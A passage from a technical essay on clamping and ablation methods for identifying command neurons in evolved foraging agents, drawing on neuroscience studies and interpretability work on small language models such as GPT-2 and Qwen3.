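| Normal or resampled (2.4 to 2.6) | 2.42 to 2.58 | 1.42 to 1.58 | Turns only towards items |
| Mean clamp (2.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 | Turns only towards items |
| Held at 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Never turns |
| Held at 10 | 8.5 | 7.5 | Always turns |

Zeroing the steady unit stops the agent from turning at all, so the unit looks vital, while clamping it at its mean makes it look irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the turning unit needs a constant contribution of about 2 from the steady unit but gets no useful information from it. Any fixed activity above 1.875 and up to 3.125 would work as well as the mean.

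The experimenter could even delete the steady unit and lower the turning unit's threshold from 2 to 0. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) states the general rule: holding a unit at a constant is equivalent to removing it and adjusting the biases of the units it feeds. (A *bias* is a constant added to a unit's input, so raising it has the same effect as lowering the threshold.)

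This unit's activity hardly changes when it is not clamped, so it cannot be switching the agent between exploration and grazing. The two extreme clamps would therefore be particularly misleading in a search for command neurons. At 0 the agent never turns, which resembles exploration, and at 10 it always turns, which resembles grazing. An experimenter who looked only at the turning indices might conclude that the unit switches between the two modes.

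### The mean-clamp screen of an S-type agent

The screen mentioned earlier used the mean clamp. Of the neurons clamped in that S-type agent, only the command neuron significantly lowered fitness when clamped. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues chose this agent because its network was simple and very successful.

The paper shows the size of the fall only in a bar chart. The chart's scale runs from 0 to 60 per cent, so the agent lost at most about 60 per cent of its fitness. It probably lost more than half, because a chart's scale usually ends just above the highest bar. The paper reports "no significant decrease" for the other interneurons, and the measurements were precise enough to detect a small one. The standard deviation of each fitness estimate was below 0.5 per cent of its value, so a fall of 1.5 per cent would have exceeded two standard errors of the difference.

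The researchers concluded from these results that the other interneurons only set the bias of other units, as the steady unit above does. In a manuscript from October 1999, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues had written that most of these interneurons also act together to drive the memory on which the command neuron depends. The screen's results fit both accounts, since clamping one unit at a time would not reveal a contribution that many units make together.

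A binary unit that switches on and off never normally takes its mean value, so clamping it there can have odd effects. Suppose a command neuron is active in 60 per cent of steps, so the mean clamp holds it at 0.6. It connects with a weight of +1 to a forward motor, which has a threshold of 0.5 and no other input at that moment, and with a weight of −1 to a turning motor, which has a threshold of 0 and receives 0.8 from elsewhere. The clamp switches both motors on together, which neither of the neuron's normal values, 0 and 1, would do with these inputs.

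| Command neuron | Forward motor's sum | Turning motor's sum | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exploration) | 1 | −0.2 | Forward |
| 0 (grazing) | 0 | 0.8 | Turn |
| 0.6 (mean clamp) | 0.6 | 0.2 | Forward and turn |

The forward motor now behaves as it does in exploration, and the turning motor as it does in grazing. This mix might explain why the real agent kept at least 40 per cent of its fitness, even though S-type agents that always explore or always graze have a fitness near zero. This is only a guess, because Aharonov-Barki and colleagues do not report the behavioural indices for the mean clamp.

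The mean clamp is therefore good for finding units whose variation matters, but the active and silent clamps are better for finding out what a binary unit does. The mean should also come from separate epochs, so that the lives used for the test do not influence the clamp value.

### Which value suits graded units

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. According to *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a zero can be so unusual that it sends a strong signal to the next unit. Cutting a single connection can have the same effect, because the receiving unit then behaves as if the sender were at zero.

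Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of the information that the component carried about the current input. *Spoofing* is the harm from the replacement value itself, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that no input ever produced. In the steady-unit example, all the damage from zeroing is spoofing.

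"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" reduces spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads the rest of the network, by clamping a component at the constant that changes the network's output least on average. No constant carries information about the input, so any damage beyond what this one causes must be spoofing. The paper tests this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that the model must complete with the right one of two names. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as a mean clamp. Most of the damage that the usual methods measured on this task therefore came from the choice of replacement.

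Values copied from a chosen situation came much closer to the best constant, with a median ratio of 89 per cent. A well-chosen situation shares most features with the current one, so the copied value fits the rest of the network. But Li and Janson point out that the copied value may still contain useful information about the current input, which would make the test underestimate the unit's contribution.

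Zero is sometimes a better value than the mean. In networks that classified small photographs, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing units did significantly less damage than holding them at their mean. *Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* could not reproduce this as a general rule. The better value depended on the type of unit, the training method and the order of removal. Zero was better in networks trained with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training. This is probably because those networks had often run with some units at zero.

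*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) also settled on zero. The mean clamp gave more variable results in the networks it studies, which score the answers of other AI models. Another option, from *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), is the value the unit takes most often. Unlike the mean, this value always occurs naturally, but clamping a binary unit to it is the same as using one of the two ordinary clamps.

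Some findings hold for any of these choices. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neurons selected for one kind of task mattered more for that kind than for others. This was true in every domain, whether the neurons were held at zero, the mean or a value from an alternative input.

The choice of value matters more when the experimenter replaces most of the network at once. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) first replaced only selected components, and zero, mean and resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of each other. It then kept only those components and replaced everything else. The network's original prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values.

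### Twelve units that passed every test but one

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a real case that closely resembles the steady unit. The network was Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with graded units, and the task consisted of ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers labelled A and B. Yavuz measured the *margin*, which is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the other. He selected twelve units from two layers according to how much zeroing them reduced the margin, and then compared several interventions:

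| Intervention | Median fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero the 12 selected units | 27% |
| Zero 12 random units from the same layers | about 0 |
| Replace the 12 selected units' values with those from other capital questions | about 0 |
| Hold the 12 selected units at their mean over other capital questions | about 0 |

The selected units passed the usual checks. They had a far larger effect than random units, and their individual effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect. Zeroing the same twelve units on ten new questions still lowered the margin by 24 per cent. Without the resampling test, these results would have suggested that the units hold the model's knowledge of capitals.

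Resampling had no effect because the units hardly varied between questions. Their median activity had a magnitude of 2.53, while the median deviation from a unit's own average was 0.12. Zeroing therefore moved a typical unit about twenty times as far as it normally varied between questions. The model's answer depended on a nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that this signal contained information specific to Paris or any other city.

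The selection method may have contributed to this result. Yavuz first ranked the units by an estimate, each unit's activity multiplied by the sensitivity of the margin to that activity. A unit with a large constant activity can score highly on this estimate. Selecting units by the effect of resampling would favour units whose variation matters.

The null result applies only to information that differs among these questions. All ten had the same format, so the units could still carry information common to them all, such as that the answer should be a letter. Values resampled from other capital questions would preserve that information, so an experimenter would have to resample from a different kind of prompt to test for it.

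The same limitation applies to a foraging agent. If an experimenter resampled the command neuron only from other moments inside the food zone, nearly all the values would be 0, and an agent grazing there would hardly change its behaviour. Values from outside the zone would often make it explore. The experimenter therefore has to sample from situations that differ in whatever is being tested.

### Random units and resampled values as controls

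Yavuz recommends two controls for any claim about a group of units. Clamping random units in the same way tests whether disturbing any group of that size would have the same effect. Resampling the selected units tests whether the network depends on how they respond to the situation or only on their usual level of activity. In his second experiment, on questions that require two-step reasoning, giving the selected units values from other questions did cause failures, so not every group is ruled out by resampling.

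The random control needs many draws, but Yavuz used only one random group per question. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares groups of neurons linked to particular concepts with random groups of the same size. A few random groups happened to include neurons on which the network depended heavily, and the spread of the results kept growing as the researchers drew more groups. They therefore used the average of 20 random groups as the main comparison and ranked each concept's group separately against 320 random ones. With 320, the smallest probability the test can give is 1/321, or about 0.3 per cent.

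A small controller has the same problem. If one of a network's 41 interneurons is a command neuron, a random group of three has a 3/41 chance, or 7 per cent, of including it. A single draw will usually miss it and suggest that random groups have no effect, while 20 draws will include it once or twice on average. The experimenter should report the whole distribution and check which units are in the groups with the largest effects. Clamping single units doesn't require random draws, because a full screen already shows what the same clamp does to every other interneuron.

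## When a unit counts as a command neuron

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues called their unit a command neuron because clamping it changed the agent's behavioural mode. Biologists had once used the term just as freely. Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, observed that most researchers applied it to any neuron that evoked some behaviour when an experimenter stimulated it, whether or not the animal normally used the neuron in this way. They proposed reserving the term for a neuron that is both necessary and sufficient for starting a particular behaviour, and gave three tests:

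1. **Natural activity.** Record the neuron while the animal receives the usual stimulus and performs the behaviour.
2. **Necessity.** Remove the neuron and check that the stimulus no longer produces the behaviour.
3. **Sufficiency.** Fire the neuron in its normal pattern and check that the complete behaviour follows.

A neuron could pass the first test merely because it receives a copy of the signal that drives the behaviour, and the second because the animal cannot move properly without it. The third test rules out both cases, but only if the experimenter strictly applies the "normal pattern" and "complete" conditions, since a strong enough electric current can make many neurons produce some movement.

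Kupfermann and Weiss (1990) recall in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* that a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* prompted the proposal. The neuron connects to a great many others and looked like an ideal command neuron, but stimulating it never evoked behaviour and only altered activity that other neurons had already started. Meanwhile, other researchers reported that the equivalent cells in related molluscs could evoke behaviour, and some called these cells command neurons.

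### Command systems

Kupfermann and Weiss also called a group of neurons a *command system* if the neurons pass the necessity and sufficiency tests together but not individually. A member that produces part of the behaviour when fired in its normal pattern is a *command element*. A member that produces nothing by itself but changes what the other members produce is a *modulatory element*.

In a foraging agent, a unit would be a command element for exploration if it made the agent ignore items to the side but did not stop it from turning back at the border of the food zone. A second unit would be a modulatory element if it had no effect when clamped alone but lengthened the agent's straight runs whenever the first unit was active.

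Hunting in young zebrafish shows why biologists need the category of "command system". *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* (2019) describes a group of brain cells that become active when the fish starts to hunt. Activating just one of these cells could set off hunting movements with no prey present, and destroying cells in the group impaired natural hunting. The researchers classed the group as a command system. A single cell is unlikely to pass the necessity test in a nervous system of this size, because other cells can do the same job.

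In the worm *C. elegans*, four classes of "command interneuron" supply 62 per cent of the chemical input to the motor neurons along the body, weighted by connection strength. But whole-brain recordings show that these cells are only one part of a distributed motor command network, according to *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (2024).

### Applying the tests to the foraging agents

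The natural-activity evidence comes from maps of the unit's average activity in each cell of the arena. In SP-type agents, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues found that the command neuron is active outside the food zone but silent in and near it. In S-type agents, it is also silent in the food zone, and its activity increases farther from the zone. Both maps match where the agents explore and graze.

However, these maps sort the activity by location rather than by what the agent was doing. A more direct test would calculate the turning indices separately for steps when the unclamped unit is active and steps when it is silent. For the SP-type agents, moving the food zone offers some further evidence. Both the unit's activity and the agent's behaviour stayed tied to the old corner, so the unit follows the mode rather than the food.

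The two clamps supply the other tests. Judging by the indices reported earlier, the results are:

| Test | Exploration (unit active) | Grazing (unit silent) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activity | Passed: the unit is mostly active outside the zone | Passed: the unit is mostly silent inside the zone |
| Necessity | Silent clamp: passed in both agents | Active clamp: passed in the SP-type agent, partly passed in the S-type agent |
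| Sufficiency | Active clamp: passed in the SP-type agent, partly passed in the S-type agent | Silent clamp: passed in both agents |

The S-type agent passes the test partially, because the active clamp reduces its turning only slightly. The clamp removes the quick return to the zone, an important part of grazing, but not the whole behaviour.

The time indices are good evidence for sufficiency because they measure each mode when it would not normally occur. An agent normally explores before it first reaches the zone, but the silent clamp makes it graze. Just after it leaves the zone, it would often still be grazing, but the active clamp makes it explore.

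The clamps use the unit's natural values, 0 and 1, though they hold them for longer than the unit normally does. In one S-type agent, the command neuron's silent periods after eating lasted 4.74 steps on average, but the silent clamp lasts the agent's whole life of 150 steps. During that long silence, the rest of the network might settle into a state it never reaches in the short ones. To test this, an experimenter could let the agent run normally, silence the unit for five steps while the agent is exploring, and then release it. If the agent grazes briefly and resumes exploring, the unit has passed a test much closer to the one Kupfermann and Weiss described.

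### A selector between two modes

The crayfish's giant fibres trigger a tail flick when they fire but produce no particular behaviour when silent, so removing them removes this trigger without imposing another behaviour. By contrast, both states of a forager's command neuron produce an organised behaviour, so silencing it replaces exploration with grazing.

This is why each clamp appears twice in the table. The silent clamp tests whether the unit's activity is necessary for exploration and whether its silence is sufficient for grazing. One can hold without the other. If an agent stopped exploring and stood still when the unit was silenced, the unit's activity would be necessary for exploration, but its silence would not be sufficient for grazing, so the unit would not be a switch between the two modes.

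It is also partly arbitrary which state counts as "on". In an earlier made-up example, a turning motor had a threshold of 0 and received 0.8 from elsewhere and −1 from the command neuron, so it was on only while the neuron was silent. Suppose a second network has a neuron that is active during grazing instead, a connection of +1 and a threshold of 1:

$$0.8 - x > 0 \quad\text{is the same condition as}\quad 0.8 + (1 - x) > 1$$

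If the other connections and thresholds change to match, the two agents behave identically. But lesioning the neuron makes the first agent graze and the second explore. An experimenter who only lesioned neurons would describe the first agent's neuron as necessary for exploration and the second's as necessary for grazing, although they do the same job. Clamping each neuron on and off shows that both select between grazing and exploration.

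Fruit fly larvae have a similar mechanism. A larva does not feed while it crawls, so it has to stop one activity to begin the other. *Stop Eating and Start Moving* (Robinson, 2014) describes experiments by Andreas Schoofs, Michael Pankratz and colleagues on a cluster of neurons that suppresses feeding movements and at the same time induces the movements of searching for food. The active clamp in a forager also ends one behaviour and starts another, but it acts on a single unit rather than a cluster of cells.

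### What "necessary and sufficient" leaves out

Very few neurons pass all three tests. *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (Neurocritic, 2018) reports that the biologists Motojiro and Motoyuki Yoshihara found only three, one each in the lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly.

The Yoshiharas also object to the phrase "necessary and sufficient". In logic, a necessary and sufficient condition is equivalent to the thing it defines. For example, a polygon is a square if and only if it has four equal sides and four equal angles. No experiment on a neuron establishes such an equivalence, because another neuron might produce the same behaviour. They suggest "indispensable" and "inducing" instead.

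Both results also depend on the conditions of the experiment, a practical difficulty that changing the words would not remove. In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study…*, an essay for The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay gives the example of a brainstem structure that is supposedly sufficient for a mouse's cries. The mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords, and the neurons between the structure and the muscles must be in a suitable state. Researchers rarely measure that state, so another team with a slightly different set-up may reach a different conclusion.

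Whether a neuron is necessary also depends on how the behaviour is defined. The fruit fly's giant fibres make it jump away from an approaching object, but *The functional organization of descending sensory-motor pathways in Drosophila* (2018) points out that they are necessary only for a particular fast take-off. A researcher who counted every take-off would reach a different conclusion from one who counted only the fast ones.

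The same could happen with a forager. Grazing is mostly turning towards items, so in an arena with no items, an agent with the unit silenced might run straight from wall to wall. The unit would then seem unnecessary for exploration, even though nothing in the network had changed. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues' results hold for arenas with about the same density of items as those in which the agents evolved.

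### Fly neurons that recruit other neurons

A neuron can also be sufficient for a behaviour because it activates many others, which then produce most of the behaviour. Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) investigated this in the fruit fly in *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*. About 1,300 *descending neurons* connect the fly's brain to its ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. Artificially activating certain small sets of them makes the fly perform a complete behaviour. Biologists call these neurons *command-like* because they are sufficient for the behaviour but nobody has shown that they are necessary.

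The researchers made three such sets sensitive to light, switched them on with light for five seconds at a time and recorded other descending neurons. Each set activated significantly more of these other neurons than the same light did in control flies. A map of the fly's brain showed direct connections that could explain this.

They then removed the flies' heads. A headless fly can live and move for hours, and light can still activate the cut fibres of the command-like neurons in the nerve cord. But these neurons can no longer recruit others in the brain. The researchers tested five flies for each set, with ten trials per fly:

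| Neurons activated | Intact fly | Other descending neurons contacted directly | Headless fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNp09 (2 neurons) | Walks forwards | 32 | Contracts its abdomen but does not walk |
| aDN2 (2 neurons) | Grooms its antennae | 23 | Draws its front legs in but does not groom |
| MDN (4 neurons) | Walks backwards | 14 | Still walks backwards |

Only the set with the fewest contacts still produced its full behaviour. Feng, Sen and colleagues had presented this same set as an example of command-type control in *Distributed control of motor circuits for backward walking in Drosophila* (2020).

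Removing the head destroys far more than the recruited neurons, so the loss of walking and grooming could have another cause. Headless flies can still walk backward, which rules out the simplest alternative, that they can no longer make coordinated movements. Braun and colleagues also predicted the results for nine more sets of neurons from the number of contacts, and the predictions held. For example, DNb02 neurons, which contact 20 other descending neurons, make an intact fly turn but only make a headless one bend its front legs. DNg14 neurons, which contact none, make the abdomen dip and vibrate with or without the head.

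The study also checked whether forced activity resembled natural activity. During backward walking, the other descending neurons showed much the same activity whether the fly walked spontaneously or because of the light. During forward walking, most neurons matched too, but the light also strongly activated a small group that was inactive during spontaneous walking. Activating DNp09 therefore produces real walking, but partly through an unnatural state of the nervous system that watching the fly would not reveal.

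An experimenter can run a cleaner version of the headless test on an evolved controller. They record the activity of the other interneurons while the agent grazes, then replay it in those interneurons while holding the command neuron active, so that the command neuron cannot recruit them. If the agent still explores, the command neuron's connections to the motors are enough to produce the behavior. If it does not, the command neuron needs the other interneurons to respond to it, and calling it sufficient without mentioning them would be misleading.

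### The case for keeping the tests

Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply to the Yoshiharas that biologists use "necessary and sufficient" as shorthand for two experiments, one in which removing something stops a process and another in which adding or activating it causes the process. Biologists who call a gene sufficient don't mean that it would work in a test tube of water. Anderson and Sternberg accept that the phrase is ambiguous for a population of neurons, because some neurons might account for the effect of activation and others for the effect of silencing.

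The Yoshiharas complained that necessity can be trivial. They imagined neurons that control leg movements, whose loss makes an animal less aggressive only because it is less energetic. Anderson and Sternberg call such a role *permissive* and compare it to petrol in a car. The car needs petrol, but it goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank. The accelerator and the gears are *instructive*, because changing them changes how the car moves. Removing any of the three stops the car, so only the opposite experiment can distinguish them. A forager's command neuron is like the gears, because it changes the behaviour in a discrete step. A unit that only keeps the forward motor working would be like petrol.

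The main argument is that a complex system contains many signals that accompany a process without causing it. Researchers on biological clocks spent years studying genes and proteins whose levels rose and fell every day only because the clock drove them, until Seymour Benzer and Ronald Konopka discovered a gene central to the clock itself. The tests are a first step in finding where to look.

This argument applies well to evolved controllers. The SP-type networks contain more than one interneuron whose activity depends on the agent's position, so activity maps alone would not have identified the switch. Some of the objections are weaker here than in animals. The experimenter clamps one unit at a time, so the same unit undergoes both tests, and the experimenter can record everything it recruits. The dependence on conditions remains, but the experimenter can measure it by repeating the clamps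 in different arenas.

Even if a unit passes the tests, they do not explain how the behaviour works. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that careful analysis of behaviour matters as much as manipulating neurons. The two were equally important in the search for the foragers' command neuron.

### What to report before using the term

A report that calls a unit a command neuron should include:

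- the unit's activity in unclamped agents, with the behavioural indices calculated separately for its active and silent steps
- the indices under both clamps, compared with the normal behaviour in each mode
- how long the clamps lasted, compared with the unit's natural active and silent periods
- the arenas used, including at least one that differs from those in which the agent evolved
- the same measurements for every other interneuron
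- whether the unit still works when the other interneurons cannot respond to it
- any test that the unit failed or passed only in part.

If a unit passes only the sufficiency test, "command-like" is the more accurate term. *Functional mapping of the molluscan brain guided by synchrotron X-ray tomography* (2025) uses the term this way for a newly found pond-snail neuron that drives the feeding rhythm when injected with current.

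## Tracing what drives the switch and how it acts

Clamping a unit shows how it affects the agent's behaviour, but not what normally turns it on or off, because a clamped unit no longer responds to its inputs. To learn this, the experimenter has to release the unit and record when it changes state. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues mapped where in the arena the command neuron was active, moved the food to see whether the pattern followed it, and examined the unit's activity in the steps after a meal. In an S-type agent, they also replaced the unit with a simple model to check how well they understood it. They then used the connection weights to explain how a single unit can change what the whole agent does.

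### Mapping activity by location

To make an activity map, the experimenter runs the unclamped agent for many epochs and counts the steps it spends in each cell of the arena. A binary unit's average activity in a cell is the fraction of those steps in which it is active. The maps that compare the two types of agent cover 2,000 epochs, or 300,000 steps, which is about 333 steps per cell on average. The agent visits some cells less often than others, so the map is less reliable there.

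Both command neurons are mostly silent in the food zone and active outside it, so they look like *place cells*, neurons in rats and other mammals whose firing depends on where the animal is. This is not very surprising in an SP-type agent, which senses its coordinates. But an S-type agent doesn't sense them, and the zone's border was unmarked in the agents mapped here, so its command neuron must be responding to something else that varies with location.

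The map cannot show what drives the switch. An agent in the food zone is in the south-western corner, has more items around it than elsewhere, and has probably eaten recently. These three conditions nearly always occur together as long as the food stays where it was during evolution.

### Moving the food

The researchers therefore tested the same agents, without evolving them further, in arenas with the food in a different place and in arenas with two food zones.

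| Arena | SP-type agent | S-type agent |
|---|---|---|
| One zone in the usual corner | Unit silent in and near the zone | Unit silent in the zone, more active farther away |
| One zone in a new place | Map unchanged, so the agent grazes in the wrong place | Silent area moves with the food, and the agent copes |
| Two zones | Agent grazes only in the south-western corner | Silent areas in both zones, and the agent grazes in both |

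The SP-type unit responds to the agent's position, whether or not there is food there, while the S-type unit responds to something connected with the food. In the arena with two zones, the S-type agent found one, grazed until food became scarce, went back to exploring, and then grazed in the other, a sequence it had never needed during evolution.

Clamping the command neuron had given much the same result in both types of agent, so more clamping would not have revealed that the neuron depends on coordinates in only one of them.

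### From coordinates to a switch

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues do not trace how an SP-type network turns two coordinates into a map of the food zone. A single binary unit could not map the zone accurately from the coordinates alone. It compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so a straight line separates its active and silent areas, but the zone is a square.

Suppose the columns and rows are numbered 1 to 30 from the south-western corner, and a unit is active when $x + y > 20$. It is correctly silent in all 100 cells of the zone, but it is also silent in 90 cells outside it, where the agent would waste time grazing among poison. Two helper units solve this. One is active when $x > 10$, the other when $y > 10$, and the command neuron is active when at least one of them is.

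The real networks may be arranged differently, but other units do seem to help the command neuron. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin report that other units performed auxiliary computations on the sensory input in controllers whose command neuron did not need feedback from the motors, such as the controller of an agent with a position sensor.

The SP-type unit's activity also depends on which way the agent is facing. When the agent faces north or east, the silent area extends farther in that direction than when it faces the opposite way. An agent that has strayed out of the zone therefore continues to graze for a while, which makes it more likely to turn back. An agent on its way in keeps exploring until it is closer. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues believe this improves fitness. When they simply enlarged the grazing area in their hand-written program, its score did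 not improve.

This dependence is puzzling because the agent cannot sense its heading. The paper does not explain it, but a delay could. If the command neuron reflects where the agent was a step or two ago, it will still be silent when the agent has just crossed the border eastwards and still be active when the agent has just arrived from the east. Signals that pass through helper units already arrive late, and a connection from the command neuron to itself could lengthen the delay. An experimenter could test this by placing a newly reset agent just outside the zone and recording the neuron before the agent moves. If a delay is the whole explanation, heading should make no difference.

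### A memory of the last meal

The S-type agents' high scores were already a possible sign of memory, and the researchers suspected a short-term memory that kept the agents grazing for several steps after each meal. To test this, they sorted the command neuron's activity by the number of steps since the agent had last eaten instead of by location.

Average activity dropped sharply right after a meal and then gradually recovered. Records of single lives show that the unit is normally active, falls silent when the agent eats, and switches back on abruptly after a varying number of steps. The average rises gradually because the unit has switched back on in more and more of the lives. The silent periods begin with meals rather than with entry into the zone, which suggests that the number of nearby items is not the main cause.

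The unit is binary, so at any moment it is either active or silent, which is too little information to specify how many steps have passed since the last meal. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues write that the unit "remembers" this number, but that is true only of the average over many lives.

The input to the unit explains the pattern. Leaving out the unit's connection to itself, the researchers found that its threshold was about one standard deviation above its average input. Three things follow:

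- While the unit is silent, its input fluctuates and occasionally exceeds the threshold, which switches the unit on.
- Once the unit is active, its connection to itself is strong enough to keep it on.
- Eating sends the unit a strong inhibitory signal that switches it off.

Suppose the fluctuating input has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1. The connection from the unit to itself adds 4 when the unit is active, and a meal subtracts 8. (Only the threshold's position comes from the study.) If the input is normally distributed, the chances are:

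| Situation | Average total input | Chance of being active in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no meal | 4 | 99.9% |
| Active, meal | 4 − 8 = −4 | practically zero |
| Silent, no meal | 0 | 16% |

The signal that the agent has eaten probably comes from its own motors. *Who Does What?* reports that the command neuron relied on feedback from the motor units when the agent had limited sensory information. The eating motor is the obvious candidate, since it is active whenever the agent eats. In the lesion experiments, the researchers disconnected the motor units from the rest of the network but let them keep controlling the body. Silencing the eating motor completely would also have stopped the agent from eating, so any loss of memory would have been hard to interpret.

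Binary units can hold a memory in this way even though their activity does not decay gradually on its own. In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin evolved networks of the same kind of unit for a counting task that also requires memory. Ruppin notes that *food arousal*, a heightened state brought on by food, also influences some command neurons in animals.

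The network is deterministic, so the apparent randomness of the restarts comes from the arrangement of the items and the smell probe's random readings. If the experimenter replays a life with the same arena, starting position and smell readings, the unit will restart at the same step. The experimenter can then find which inputs cause the restart by removing one item or changing one reading and checking whether the restart still happens.

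### How long the memory lasts

The silent periods after meals, which averaged 4.74 steps in one S-type agent, always lasted at least one step. The remaining time roughly followed an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.26 per step. The average length according to this distribution is

$$1 + \frac{1}{0.26} \approx 4.85 \text{ steps}$$

which is within about 2 per cent of the observed value. This is not strong support for the distribution, because a rate fitted to the data will usually give about the right average. The shape is more informative. With an exponential distribution, the unit is as likely to restart after ten silent steps as after two, so it does not count down from a fixed number.

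The fit is only approximate, however. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues found that the unit was much more likely to restart near a wall than elsewhere.

### Replacing the unit with a model

They therefore described the unit with a model that has two restart probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

1. If the agent has just eaten, the unit becomes silent.
2. If the unit is silent and the agent senses a wall, the unit becomes active with probability $p$.
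3. If the unit is silent and the agent does not sense a wall, the unit becomes active with probability $q$.
4. If the unit is active and the agent has not eaten, the unit stays active.

To test the model, the researchers inserted it into an evolved S-type agent. At every step, the model set the command neuron's state, replacing the effect of the neuron's own inputs. The rest of the network updated normally, and the agent still had to find food and move using its evolved weights. The researchers repeated this for values of $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 1 and measured the agent's fitness for each combination.

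| What sets the command neuron's state | $p$ | $q$ | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best mounted model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| Its own inputs, in the best evolved agent | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The model's best score is 93 per cent of the evolved agent's, while S-type agents that only explore or only graze score near zero. Most of the benefit of the switch therefore comes from a simple rule: go silent after a meal, then restart at random, more readily at walls.

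The remaining difference of 0.03, or 0.9 food items per life, is small but well above the measurement error. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues suggest that the real unit's chance of restarting varies in other useful ways that the model leaves out.

Mounting a model can reveal a mistake that clamping would not. If the researchers had chosen the wrong trigger, such as entering a crowded area, the clamps would have given the same results, but the mounted model would probably have scored badly. A good score shows that the rule is sufficient for most of the agent's performance, but not that the network computes the rule the way the model does.

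The paper calls the evolved values of $p$ and $q$ near-optimal, and they do lie on the high ridge of the fitness surface, although the evolved $p$ is well below the best value of 0.8. "Optimal" applies only within this two-parameter model. The evolved unit outscored the best version of the model, so better rules exist, but the study doesn't establish how much better a rule could be.

#### What the two probabilities do

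A low $q$ keeps the agent grazing while meals are frequent. With $q = 0.08$ and no walls nearby, the unit has a 92 per cent chance of staying silent in each step after the first. The chance that it stays silent for the whole gap between two meals is:

- 72 per cent if the meals are 5 steps apart ($0.92^4$)
- 31 per cent if they are 15 steps apart ($0.92^{14}$)
- 9 per cent if they are 30 steps apart ($0.92^{29}$).

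The agent therefore tends to stay where food is plentiful and leave when it becomes scarce, even though no unit measures how much food there is. This explains why the S-type agent moved on to the second zone in the two-zone test. The unit's average activity increases with distance from the food because an agent far from the zone has usually gone a long time without eating, or has not eaten at all.

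If both probabilities were 0, the agent would explore until its first meal and then graze for the rest of its life. *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?* similarly describes the command neuron as a unit that switches the agent to foraging as soon as it eats its first food item. This description omits the return to exploration, which an S-type agent needs if it strays from the zone. It also does not fit SP-type agents, whose command neuron does not respond to meals.

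The high value of $p$ is harder to explain, because being next to a wall is not a sign that the agent has left the food zone. Cells next to a wall are slightly more common inside the zone (19 of 100) than outside it (97 of 800). Perhaps grazing against a wall is inefficient because there are fewer cells to inspect, and a short burst of exploration takes the agent to a fresh part of the zone. The researchers do not test this.

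The probabilities are also difficult to reconcile with the silent periods, which average 4.74 steps. After the first step, they last another 3.74 steps on average, so the unit restarts with an average probability of 1/3.74, or 0.27, per step. The agent would have to sense a wall in about 43 per cent of those steps to produce this average from probabilities of 0.51 at walls and 0.08 elsewhere. If it spent equal time in every cell of the food zone and faced each direction equally often, it would sense one in only about 15 per cent. The agent may spend a lot of time along the walls, or the two sets of figures may come from different agents. Anyone who repeats this analysis should measure the silent periods, the two probabilities and the share of steps near walls in the same agent to check whether the figures agree.

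### Changing the amount of poison

The restarts depend on fluctuating input, and poison causes much of the fluctuation, so changing the amount of poison should change the memory. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested one S-type agent for 1,500 epochs with 0, 100, 250 (the usual number) and 450 poison items, and plotted the command neuron's activity against the time since the last meal.

With more poison than usual, the curve kept its shape but the length of the memory changed. With less poison, the curve became distorted and eventually stopped rising steadily, so the unit's activity became a poor indicator of how long ago the agent had eaten.

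Without any poison, the agents' performance fell by 10 per cent, even though they could no longer eat poison or waste steps inspecting it. A drop of this size would lower a fitness of 0.42 to about 0.38. The researchers conclude that evolution had adapted the memory to the usual amount of poison and made use of an apparently harmful feature of the arena.

Their explanation is plausible, but the drop in fitness doesn't prove it. Other parts of the network also evolved among 250 poison items and might work less well without them. Testing an agent with the mounted model in an arena without poison would help to check this. The model's restart probabilities don't depend on poison, so the agent should do no worse there if the memory alone causes the loss. If it also loses about 10 per cent, the cause is elsewhere in the network.

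### How one network behaves as two

The command neuron affects movement through its outgoing connections. When it is active, it adds its weights to the inputs of the motor units, and when it is silent, it adds nothing. In the simple S-type network that the researchers analysed, the total input to motor unit $i$ is approximately

$$h_i = \text{sensor input}_i + \text{motor feedback}_i + b_i + w_i c$$

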